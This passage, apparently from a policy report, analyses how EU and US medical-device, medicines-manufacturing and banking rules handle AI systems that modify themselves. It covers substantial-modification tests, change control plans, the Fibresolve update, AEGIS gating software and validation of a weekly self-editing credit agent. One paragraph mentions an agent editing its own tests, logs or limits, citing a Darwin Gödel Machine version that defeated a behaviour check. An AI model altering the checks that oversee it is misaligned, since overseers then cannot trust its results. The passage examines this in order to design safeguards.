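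The Omnibus brings the procedures closer together but keeps the tests separate. The AI Act's requirements will form part of the device assessment, so a manufacturer should not need two assessments. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because device law already provides equal protection. This could mean that a change affects fewer requirements, but the Commission's power does not cover the definition of substantial modification. Khan and Saeed recommend that manufacturers coordinate the two reviews.

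### The FDA's test

Federal regulations require a new submission for a device cleared in the same way as Synapse if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, even if the change has not been found to cause harm. A major change to the intended use also requires one. The manufacturer makes the initial judgement about whether a submission is needed and records its reasons.

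The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change to an Existing Device* (2017) explains the test for software. (A 510(k) is the submission that leads to a clearance.) The guidance is not binding. It generally accepts a written record, with no new submission, when a change only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the device to the specification of the most recently cleared version. A submission is likely to be necessary if the change:

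- creates or alters a risk of significant harm that existing safeguards do not adequately control;
- requires a new or different safeguard against such harm; or
- could significantly affect clinical functions or performance closely tied to the intended use.

When a new submission is necessary, the manufacturer must file it at least 90 days before it plans to start distributing the changed device. The EU rules also depend on having time to assess a change before it reaches patients. A system that installs its own changes immediately leaves no such time, so its developer would have to make it hold changes for a decision before installing them.

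### Applying the tests to three cases

Suppose a self-modifying program is approved only to mark possible nodules on lung scans, and its maker has no approved plan for future changes. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to three changes, based on a reading of the rules rather than on regulators' decisions.

| Change | EU AI Act | EU device law | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program lowers its threshold for marking a nodule, then restores it | Lowering it is probably a substantial modification; restoring it is not | Lowering it may need the notified body's approval | Lowering it probably needs a submission; restoring it needs a record |
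| It makes 100 small changes | Substantial once their combined effect touches compliance | May need approval once they could affect safety or performance | Needs a submission once the combined effect could be significant |
| It adds a tool that rates nodules as benign or malignant | Probably a substantial modification | Probably needs the notified body's approval | Needs a new submission |

Suppose the program marks any area that scores above 60 out of 100. On Monday it lowers this threshold to 50, and on Friday it goes back to 60. At 50, the program would probably find more real nodules and produce more false marks, so the original study no longer describes its performance. The original evidence applies again once the threshold is back at 60. Under the FDA's guidance, a return to the cleared specification would not normally need a submission.

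However, an unapproved version read the scans taken between Monday and Friday. A reviewer who compared the program before and after that week would find no difference, so the change would show up only in a log. Restoring the threshold would also not restore the approved version if the program still used lessons it had saved from those scans.

Decisions on individual cases can also remain in effect after the change is reversed. If Akhtyamov's screen raised its ownership threshold from 25% to 40% for a week, it could clear an applicant despite a 30% stake that it would have flagged before. Restoring the 25% threshold would not reopen that applicant's case.

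Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 changes to a program that detects nodules. Each change lowers the share of nodules found by 0.1 percentage points, and the manufacturer treats a fall of two points as significant. If it compares each version only with the one before, all 100 changes pass, and the share found falls by ten points in total. If it compares each version with the last approved one, the twentieth change reaches the limit.

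The FDA's guidance supports the latter method, telling manufacturers to compare a changed device with the most recently cleared version and to consider all the changes since then together. The AI Act's definition refers to "a change" and does not explain how to combine several. But judging compliance against a version that nobody had assessed would make little sense, and Khan and Saeed's use of the performance recorded in the technical documentation would also reveal the total decline. The twentieth change may be no worse than the first nineteen, so a manufacturer that looked only for a single bad change could miss the total decline.

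**A new tool can widen the intended use.** The program now connects itself to a tool that estimates whether a nodule is cancerous. Fujifilm's clearance for Synapse specifically excludes this use. The FDA would very likely consider the shift from helping radiologists find nodules to helping diagnose them a major change in intended use.

The AI Act is less clear because the provider defines the intended purpose. On a formal reading, the purpose stays the same as long as the instructions still describe a program for finding nodules. Khan and Saeed discuss a similar problem in deciding which clinical software should count as a medical device. They prefer to judge software by its foreseeable influence on decisions about individual patients, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid regulation with a disclaimer. The same reasoning supports treating the cancer estimate as a change of purpose.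 Even on the formal reading, the new tool could affect compliance, because the original assessment of risk and accuracy didn't cover cancer estimates.

Responsibility is also uncertain. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a hospital that substantially modified the program could take on the provider's legal duties. The original provider would then have to supply technical documents, information about known weaknesses, and access for testing. This arrangement works if hospital staff connected the tool, but it is much harder to apply if the program found and connected it on its own, because neither the hospital nor the provider made the change in the ordinary sense.

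Repeating the original validation study might not reveal the problem. The program could find nodules as well as before and pass every test, because those tests don't check its cancer assessments.

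## Freezing the system or approving its changes in advance

A regulator that relies on evidence about one version of a system can keep that evidence valid by requiring the system to stay unchanged during use. It can also approve certain changes in advance. Draft EU guidance on medicine manufacturing would require the most important systems to stay unchanged, while US law lets medical device makers get changes approved before making them.

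### The EU's draft guidance for medicine factories

Companies that make medicines for the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules that keep each batch safe and consistent. In July 2025, European regulators published a draft of Annex 22 for consultation. It is the first part of their GMP guidance specifically about AI. Scilife, a software vendor, gives the example of a camera system that grades each tablet as accept or reject.

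The draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, says manufacturers should use only static and deterministic AI models in "critical" uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. A static model does not change during use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. This rules out models that keep learning. The draft also excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. For non-critical uses, a manufacturer may use a language model if a qualified person takes responsibility for its outputs.

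A manufacturer can still retrain or replace a static model, but only through a documented process. Staff must record every change to the model, the system around it or the production process, decide whether the model needs retesting, and fully justify any decision not to retest it. They must also be able to detect unauthorised changes. Because these duties cover the whole system, a company couldn't comply by freezing the weights while letting the software rewrite its own thresholds.

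Regulators had not finalised the draft by August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Consultation closed in late 2025, and European Pharmaceutical Review reported that regulators expected to finish the text in 2026 but might need longer. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 and is reconsidering the exclusion of adaptive and generative models. It also reports that many commenters wanted the requirements to depend on the risk of each use, with no outright ban on particular technologies. IntuitionLabs adds that the annex would only help companies interpret EU law and would not itself be binding.

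### What freezing costs

A frozen system can still lose accuracy through drift. An adaptive system could compensate for shifts in patient populations, clinical practice and measurement, as Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) explain in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*. Carvalho and colleagues point out that a frozen system also makes no use of the data hospitals collect after its release.

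Freezing a model is probably less of a problem in a factory than in a hospital. The Annex 22 draft gives a change in lighting as an example of what monitoring should detect, and factory staff can restore the lighting. A hospital whose patients have become older cannot bring back the previous population, so it needs a better model.

The decline may also go unnoticed. Manufacturers report adverse events to the FDA, but a gradual loss of accuracy is not an adverse event. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 adverse events involving AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The reviewers concluded that the reporting system was not good enough for assessing whether such devices were safe and effective.

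Even when a manufacturer knows about a problem, the approval process can delay the fix. Carvalho and colleagues note that some AI devices have taken more than a year to gain approval. Freyer and colleagues write that manufacturers in the EU often keep the model static once the device is on the market because of the paperwork and cost of reassessment.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

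A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer make certain updates without waiting for a new FDA decision each time. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA authorises both together. The plan is optional.

Congress gave PCCPs a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA explains that a manufacturer needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan, provided the device keeps its intended use. If the FDA cleared the original device by comparing it with an older one, the changed device must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device.

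Section 515C applies to every type of medical device. The FDA's recommendations for AI are in non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The FDA issued the final guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The update removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to The FDA Group's newsletter.

A plan has three parts. In the **description of modifications**, the maker of a program that finds lung nodules might name a new type of scanner it expects hospitals to buy and state how well the updated program should perform on that scanner's images. The FDA recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data to improve its performance, accepting new kinds of input, and adapting a device to a subgroup of the patients it already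 covers.

The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers data collection, retraining, performance tests, the release of the update and what to tell users. The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance. For the new scanner, the manufacturer might commit to testing the program on images from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and to releasing the update only if the program found at least a set share of the nodules.

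The **impact assessment** compares the benefits and risks of each change with those of the unmodified device, then considers the combined effect of the changes. For example, the scanner update and an update that speeds up the program might each be safe alone, but together they could cause the program to miss more nodules.

*Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar by FDA staff, describes a hypothetical imaging device that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above a set level. A new version that is 20% faster and equally accurate needs no submission, but a version for use with a different dose of the drug needs one because the plan did not include that change and it could significantly affect safety.

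The FDA treats the plan as part of the authorised device, and a manufacturer will generally need a new submission to change the plan. This solves one problem with approving the update process for a self-modifying system, because the system could make only the changes the plan allows and could not rewrite the plan itself.

### Automatic changes, local changes and changes outside the plan

The plan should state whether software will install each change automatically or a person will take part. The FDA says it will consider plans with automatic changes, which it also calls continuous learning, but that they are more complex. It suggests that manufacturers set "boundaries or guardrails" on what automatic updates can do and discuss the plan with the agency before submitting it. A self-modifying device is therefore possible under US law, though the FDA has not promised to accept one. FDA staff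 confirmed in the webinar that the guidance also applies to generative AI but has no specific recommendations for it.

Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), manufacturers must still review, approve and document design changes. The manufacturer of a self-updating device would presumably have to show how an automatic change could meet this requirement.

Changes may be global (the same for every copy of the device) or local (different for particular hospitals or patients). For local changes, the plan should explain which conditions justify the difference. It should also state how often updates are expected, which could range from once a year or less to continuously. If 200 hospitals each received their own local update every month, the manufacturer would have 2,400 versions to document in a year.

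Ballard Spahr (2025), a US law firm, summarises the August version of the guidance as requiring a new submission whenever a change is not in the plan or cannot meet the plan's methods or pass marks. The FDA's procedure is a little more lenient for changes that are not in the plan. The manufacturer applies the ordinary test for device changes, so it may only need to record a minor correction.

A change that is in the plan but does not follow the protocol will probably need a submission, because plans contain only changes that would normally require one. If the manufacturer releases the change without one, the device will generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can seize the device or seek a court order. A manufacturer may decide not to make a planned change.

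Section 515C also limits how far a product can move from its original evidence through a series of planned changes. A company seeking clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a predetermined change control plan must use the version from before the planned changes. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

### The Fibresolve update

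IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. IPF can be hard to distinguish from more than 200 related diseases. If scans are inconclusive, the patient may need a surgical biopsy, which can cause serious complications or death. The FDA authorised the first version of Fibresolve in 2024, along with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

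*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), co-written by IMVARIA staff, describes an update made under the plan. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). The program combines the results of both networks, but uses version 1 when the extra information is missing.

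Under the protocol, version 2 had to meet the original device's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. IMVARIA also had to show that version 2 was no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure. It had to keep the training and test patients separate and compare the versions in subgroups.

The company tested both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, 83 of whom had IPF. The patients came from two US centres, and doctors had examined surgical tissue from 94.7% of them, so the diagnoses used to judge both versions were unusually reliable. The most relevant results come from 137 patients with detailed, thin-slice scans, the type Fibresolve is intended for.

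| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 137 with thin-slice scans | Specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 met the requirements, but the evidence that it is better is weak. Among all 300 patients, it found three more cases of IPF and gave three fewer false positives. The two versions disagreed about only ten patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvements modest. Both versions found only 11.8% of IPF cases among patients whose lungs still worked well, so the update did not help with the patients who are hardest to diagnose.

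The plan did not require an improvement. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity ran from 1.2 points worse to 9.1 points better, well inside the ten-point limit. With similar uncertainty, a version that found three fewer cases than version 1 would probably have passed too. If each update were compared only with the previous version, losses could add up, as they did over the 100 small changes to the nodule program, although the fixed targets would eventually stop the decline.

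People at IMVARIA chose, built and tested this update, so Fibresolve is not self-modifying. But the update shows that a plan can authorise a substantial change, since it added a neural network and three new inputs.

Carvalho and colleagues counted 53 devices with a PCCP that the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024, including 15 that used AI. Those 15 were about 1.5% of the 1,016 AI devices authorised by then. The share may have risen since, because the FDA finalised its guidance only in December 2024. Freyer and colleagues say that manufacturers' experience in the US shows that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept.

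### Planned changes in EU law

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them by the time of the initial conformity assessment and described in the technical documentation how the system will stay compliant.

The Act gives much less detail than the FDA about what a plan should contain. Carvalho and colleagues criticise it for leaving unclear which changes a provider can make without reassessment. The Commission is due to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which may clarify this.

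The exemption could be especially generous in finance. Because the provider of a credit-scoring system checks its own compliance, it could both write and approve its list of planned changes. An outside authority might examine the list later, but nobody outside the company would have to approve it before the system went on sale. In the US, by contrast, a medical device maker needs the FDA's agreement first.

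For medical devices, Article 43(4) solves only part of the problem because the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has its own rules on changes. Afdideh and colleagues say that no EU law yet creates an equivalent of the PCCP. In December 2025, the Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the MDR. A manufacturer would submit a plan with its application and could then make the listed changes without a new authorisation. According to Freyer and colleagues, the proposal was still in the legislative process on 26 August 2026.

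They welcome the idea but think it will not be enough for agents or for AI that continues to learn. They want the Commission to specify what evidence and monitoring a plan needs and when a change outside it should lead to reassessment. The proposal would also create regulatory sandboxes, in which manufacturers and regulators could test adaptive systems together for a limited time. Sandboxes could produce useful evidence about self-modifying devices, but testing a device in one would not authorise it for general use.

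Another part of the proposal could let some changing systems avoid this kind of review. Hospitals can already build devices for their own use without a full conformity assessment if no equivalent is on sale. The proposal would let them keep using such a device for ten years after an equivalent went on sale and, in some circumstances, share it with other hospitals. Freyer and colleagues warn that AI could remain in routine use for long periods without a notified body ever examining it.

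### Software that decides which updates to release

A company that frequently updates a model needs a consistent way to apply the pass marks in its plan. AEGIS, designed by Afdideh and colleagues in Sweden, automates this work. One part of the software adds new data and retrains the model, another measures performance and drift, and a third decides whether to approve the new version, approve it conditionally, send it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm warns when the version already in use may be failing.

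The researchers tested AEGIS with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used public hospital data and tested every new version on the same 4,067 patients. AEGIS applied these rules in order:

1. Reject the version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it for clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66, its specificity is below 0.60, or its performance has fallen too far below that of the initial model. For sensitivity, the allowed fall was 0.015.
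3. Approve it conditionally if the drift score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the incoming data have changed, is between 0.30 and 0.70.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

In the first rounds, the new data came from the same hospital. The researchers then designed rounds 6 to 10 to produce every type of decision.

| Round | What happened | Sensitivity | Specificity | Drift score | Decision |
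|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial model | 0.723 | 0.933 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 1–5 | More data from the same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6 | Data from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | 0.412 | Approve conditionally |
| 7 | Clean new data, but contaminated training data | 0.702 | 0.950 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 0.956 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
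| 9 | Clean data | 0.824 | 0.856 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 0.999 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

The alarm is separate because rejecting an unsafe update does not make patients safe if the old version is also failing on the new data, as it was in round 10. The alarm in round 8 also concerned the old version, and Afdideh and colleagues argue that a failing old version is a reason to release a good new one sooner.

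Some of the other decisions are harder to defend. In round 7, AEGIS sent a version for clinical review because its sensitivity was 0.021 below the initial model's. In round 8, the gap was larger, at 0.026, but AEGIS recorded the new version as passing the same check. A manufacturer would have to explain this inconsistency before relying on the software.

The decision in round 9 depended heavily on the choice of pass marks. AEGIS approved the version outright because its sensitivity was high. However, its specificity was 0.856, compared with 0.933 for the initial model, so the share of patients without sepsis whom it wrongly flagged had more than doubled, from 6.7% to 14.4%. Afdideh and colleagues stress that their pass marks are only illustrative and that a real product would need pass marks based on an analysis of possible harm.

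They also tested whether AEGIS could recognise real differences between two hospitals by measuring how well its drift score distinguished batches of patients from the original hospital from batches from the other one. The area under the ROC curve was 0.82 with 25 patients per batch and 1.00 with 100 or more. At the preset threshold of 0.30, AEGIS raised no false alarms and detected every batch from the other hospital when batches had at least 500 patients. A clinic that saw 20 patients a day would need 25 working days to collect that many.

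The drift score detects changes in the incoming data, such as older patients or different laboratory values. It cannot detect when the same symptoms and test results come to mean something different, as might happen when a new disease appears. Afdideh and colleagues also applied AEGIS to brain-tumour scans with real differences between image collections, but they describe the work as a proof of concept, not a clinical evaluation.

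### Changes that nobody can list in advance

The main objection to PCCPs is that a manufacturer can list only the changes it can foresee. Freyer and colleagues say that makers of innovative AI devices often cannot foresee these changes when they apply for approval. The objection is even stronger for self-modifying systems, because people build them partly to find improvements that people have not thought of.

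One reply is that a plan can limit what the system may change and specify the test that every new version must pass, without listing the exact changes. Predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) already work partly this way. A manufacturer that plans to retrain a neural network does not know what the new weights will be, but it can specify the data, the training method and the required results. The FDA's suggested guardrails for automatic updates follow the same idea.

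The reply works best when the limits on a change also limit its effects. Suppose a plan lets a nodule program set its own threshold from 55 to 65 out of 100. If the threshold must be a whole number, there are only 11 possible settings, and the manufacturer could test them all before applying to the FDA, without having to predict which one the program would use.

Retraining has far more possible results, but the program still takes a scan and marks nodules, so the manufacturer can test every new version on the same kind of scans. The test may miss a problem with a rare type of nodule, but that can also happen when people design the update.

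A plan could also let an agent choose from a menu of instructions that doctors have already reviewed individually. Just 20 optional instructions would allow more than a million combinations, too many to test them all in advance, but the software could test a combination before using it.

Free text is much harder to limit. A plan might restrict an agent's notes to 50 words about chest pain, but "reassure the patient before ordering tests" would fit and could be dangerous. A note could also lead a nodule program to start classifying growths as cancerous or not. That would change its intended use, which section 515C does not allow under any PCCP.

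With free text, the test has to provide nearly all the protection, but the effect of one note may be too small to measure. Even with 300 patients, the Fibresolve study could not show a clear difference between two versions, even though one had an extra neural network. A test of that size would probably miss the effect of a single note, even if the note harmed a small group of patients.

A plan that let an agent write any note it found useful would probably not meet the FDA's recommendation that changes be specific and testable. A developer could instead give the agent a form with fixed options for details such as the patient's allergies and preferred language, and let it use each entry only for that patient. This would make a plan practical, but the agent would lose most of its ability to learn from one patient how to treat another.

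Whether changes to an agent's code can be approved in advance depends on which parts the agent can edit. If it can edit its whole program, it may be able to alter the test, the log or the limits on its changes, as one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a check on its behaviour. An agent that rewrote its own modification protocol would also be outside its predetermined change control plan (PCCP), even if the new version performed better.

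A developer could let the agent rewrite only one component, which receives a scan and returns a list of marks, and run that component without access to anything else. The task would then be as fixed as in retraining, and a plan could cover new code much as it covers new weights. If the agent were not limited to one component, the plan would have to prevent it from changing at least the test, the log and the means of restoring an earlier version. The FDA would still have little basis for judging in advance what the rest of the program might become.

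## Independent validation in banks and trading firms

A bank usually doesn't need a regulator's permission to change one of its models. Its own staff test the change and decide whether to use it, following a procedure called model risk management. Regulators examine how well they do this. US regulators define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition covers a program that estimates each borrower's chance of default, but not simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet.

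Model risk is the possibility of financial harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. For example, staff may misuse a good model of mortgage defaults by applying it to credit cards.

### How the procedure works

The current US guidance is attached to the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2 to banks, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks commonly begin with an inventory of the models they use or are developing. The entry for a mortgage default model might record its owner, purpose, known weaknesses and last validation date.

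The bank then ranks its models by materiality, which depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A model that helps set the capital behind a $20 billion mortgage portfolio would rank near the top, and one that predicts how many calls a help line will get would rank near the bottom. The bank tests higher-ranked models more thoroughly. It may only need to keep an immaterial model on the list and check whether it is becoming more important.

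Validation takes place both before and after a model's launch, and has two main parts. Validators assess whether the model is conceptually sound by examining its design, assumptions and data, along with the developers' own tests. They also compare the model's estimates with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. If a model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of defaulting within a year, about 200 should have defaulted by the end of that year. If 400 did, the bank would have to consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

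All this work should meet the standard of "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence and influence in the bank. An analyst who finds a serious error but cannot delay the launch does not provide effective challenge.

The guidance lets each bank choose who then approves the model for use, and many banks use a committee or a senior manager. Monitoring continues after approval. If performance falls outside the bank's limits, staff may adjust the model or develop a new one, which usually leads to more validation.

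### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For 15 years, the main US guidance on model validation was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the regulator of national banks, issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 introduced effective challenge as a guiding principle and called for banks to review each model at least once a year and validate material changes.

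The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance keeps the inventory, effective challenge, both parts of validation, and monitoring, but it doesn't set an annual review. How often a bank should validate a model depends on factors such as the model's purpose, the available data, and how often and how much the model changes. The guidance also no longer states separately that banks should validate material changes. A bank whose model changes frequently therefore has a reason to validate it more often, but the guidance doesn't fix a point at which it must do so.

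The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business beyond ordinary community banking.

Because the guidance is non-binding, a bank will not face supervisory criticism for not following it, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that announced it to national banks. The agencies can still act if a bank manages model risk so poorly that it leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. For example, an examiner could not object merely because a bank had skipped a validation, but could object if the bank was making unsafe loans as a result.

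### What the exclusion leaves in place

The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance does apply to other kinds of AI, such as a neural network that predicts defaults.

Akhtyamov's compliance screen would probably be outside the guidance for another reason. The agencies exclude fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The screen's 25% ownership rule looks like one of these, and it would be excluded even if a bank employee had written it.

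The agencies also withdrew two older documents relevant to a credit pipeline, the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on applying model risk management to systems that detect money laundering.

Banks that run such agents must still obey the laws on lending, sanctions and money laundering, whether a person or a program makes the decision, and the ban on unsafe or unsound practices still applies. The agencies say that a bank's existing risk management should determine the controls for any system the guidance does not cover. Neither these laws nor the agencies' statement specifies when a change to an agent requires a new validation.

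In April, the agencies said they would ask the public for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". Such a request imposes no rules but helps agencies decide whether to act (The Daily Record, 2026). The agencies do not seem to have issued this request by mid-November. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) summarizes recent regulation, including the April guidance and a framework from state bank supervisors, but lists no request for information. The FDIC has published a different request, about its examinations of banks' information technology, which mentions agentic AI as one of several emerging technologies (FedScoop, *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

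### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for examining banks' use of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general and does not imply a system smarter than people. The framework is mainly about generative and agentic systems.

The OCC's (2026) guidance is written for examiners and creates no new duties for banks. Examiners may use it to decide what to ask about a system's purpose, risks, controls, oversight, resilience and testing. The OCC advises them to focus on what could go wrong and how much the system does by itself. It notes that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This approach is a better way to judge a screening rule than the April definition of a model, which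 can exclude a rule because it is simple, even if thousands of decisions depend on it.

Under the OCC's framework, a bank may document an agent's purpose, the data it can use and what it may do without a person, both before deployment and after a material change. The OCC suggests writing these limits so that staff can test them, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). If an agent acts outside its approved purpose, the bank may treat this as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

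Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that the bank may reassess a system's risk after a material change and authorise somebody to approve it at important stages. Some model risk management principles can still help, but the bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how quickly the system changes. Steptoe's lawyers report that the OCC thinks validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes through new prompts, model updates or changes by a supplier.

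The framework includes four illustrative risk tiers. Real-time credit decisions are an example of the highest tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting is an example of the second-highest (Legal 500, *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk*, 2026). An agent can therefore move up a tier if the bank stops having a loan officer review its recommendations, even if the model hasn't changed.

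The OCC's language is permissive throughout, describing what a bank "may" document and "could" consider. The OCC does not define a material change or say how soon a bank must test one. It also supervises only some US banks, while state agencies supervise about 79%, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The state agencies' umbrella group published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners in September 2026.

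### A credit agent that rewrites its rule every week

Suppose a bank's AI agent checks business applicants with a screen like Akhtyamov's. Each Monday, the agent reviews the previous week's errors and edits its own rule. One week it might raise the ownership threshold from 25% to 30%, and the next stop flagging one kind of news story. The bank clears 1,000 applicants a week and, as in Akhtyamov's simulation, an analyst reviews 5% of them.

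An inventory can accommodate weekly changes to the rule. The bank would list the agent once and have software save each version of the rule with its date, adding 52 versions a year. Staff could then look up which version had cleared a particular applicant.

Ranking the agent also works if the bank considers everything the agent can do, not only what its current rule does. An agent that can stop flagging whole categories of applicant belongs in a high tier even when it changes nothing that week. The bank would need to review the ranking if somebody gave the agent more authority, such as the power to approve loans.

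The procedure fails at validation because a week produces too few results for outcomes analysis. The review of conceptual soundness is manageable, since a compliance expert can read a new threshold in minutes and judge whether it makes sense.

Suppose the old rule wrongly cleared 2% of the applicants it passed, and the new one wrongly clears 4%. The analyst reviews 50 cleared applicants a week, so the expected number of errors in the sample rises from one to two. Even if the analyst recognises every error, there is about a 40% chance of seeing no more than one under the new rule, and about a 26% chance of seeing two or more under the old one. The sample is therefore weak evidence of which rule is better, and the agent replaces the new rule by the following Monday.

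If the rule stayed the same for 13 weeks, the analyst would review 650 cleared applicants and could expect to find 13 errors under the old rule and 26 under the new one, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. Reviewing 650 in one week would mean checking 65% of the applicants that the agent cleared, which would remove much of the benefit of automating the work.

The problem is worse for an agent that decides who gets a loan, because borrowers may take months or years to default. If the agent rewrote its rule every week, a bank that measured defaults over 12 months would finish judging the first rule after the agent had written about 50 more. The bank can get some evidence sooner by testing each new rule on past loans with known outcomes. But it doesn't know whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid, so past loans are a poor guide to a rule that would accept similar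 applicants.

Staff time is another limit. If a full validation takes one team four weeks, validating 52 versions a year would take four teams working full-time on a single agent, or 208 team-weeks. A bank could avoid this by classifying most edits as immaterial, but small edits can add up, as they did in the nodule program. At one percentage point a week, the ownership threshold would rise from 25% to 40% in 15 weeks. The bank would therefore have to compare each version with the last validated one.

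Effective challenge is also harder when there is no human developer. A validator normally asks a developer why she chose one design over another and what she tried first. The agent can produce an explanation, but the validator must check separately whether it fits the evidence. The people who built the agent should not validate its edits, because they have an interest in showing that it works. A second program could help with the checking, but it could not stop a release unless the bank had given it that authority.

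The remaining steps, approval and monitoring, depend on validation. A manager who approved each edit on Monday would do so before any results existed. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* reports that the OCC warns against this kind of nominal approval and expects reviewers to have the expertise, information and authority to reject an action. Monitoring would also become less informative, because a quarterly report on the screen would combine the results of 13 versions, and several good ones could hide a bad one.

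The simplest remedy is to let the agent propose edits every week but release them only once a quarter. Validators would then have one combined change to examine and enough results from the previous version to compare it with. The bank would lose some speed, but much of it was of little use because nobody could tell whether the weekly edits were improvements.

The bank could instead borrow the idea of a predetermined change control plan from medical devices. Validators might test every whole-percentage threshold from 20% to 25% on past cases and let the agent choose among them. US bank guidance has no formal equivalent, but it does not prevent a bank from adopting such a plan as its own policy.

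If the bank rented the agent from a supplier, it would also need a contract giving it advance notice of the supplier's own updates and time to test them. In its framework, the OCC encourages banks to consider whether they have such a right, according to the National Law Review.

### What other rules require when a model changes

European rules are stricter for the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. A bank needs its supervisor's permission before it uses its own credit-risk model for this purpose, and again before it makes a material change to the model. A model that underestimates risk lets the bank hold less capital, so the bank has a financial reason to approve changes that lower its risk estimates.

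A 2014 EU regulation, which the European Banking Authority has since proposed to revise, set numerical tests for these changes. A change is material if, for example, it lowers the risk-weighted value of the loans covered by the model by 15% or more. Risk-weighted value counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones and determines how much capital the bank needs. The bank must notify the supervisor two months before making some smaller changes and can report the rest afterwards. The bank may not split one material change into several smaller ones.

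These rules would make weekly self-modification almost impossible in the most important parts of a credit-risk model. They also deal better than the US guidance with the threshold that rises one point a week, because a bank could not present a planned series of small steps as unrelated changes. But the rule against splitting a change assumes that somebody planned the whole change. An agent might reach a 40% threshold through 15 separate decisions, each based on that week's errors, with no overall plan.

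The numerical test also focuses on capital, and a change that treated one group of borrowers unfairly could leave total capital almost the same. The rules do not apply to a compliance screen like Akhtyamov's, which does not estimate credit risk or feed into the capital calculation.

EU rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, come closer to what a self-modifying system needs. Before an investment firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must test the algorithm away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The tests must show that the algorithm does what the firm intends, obeys the rules of the market and does not contribute to disorderly trading. The firm's risk managers must also produce a validation report on its trading systems every year.

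For every material change to its trading software, the firm has to record when the change happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A self-modifying algorithm could fill in the date and the content automatically. It isn't obvious who made the change, since no person wrote it. The firm could name the employee responsible for the algorithm, but this would only be meaningful if that employee had seen the change before it took effect.

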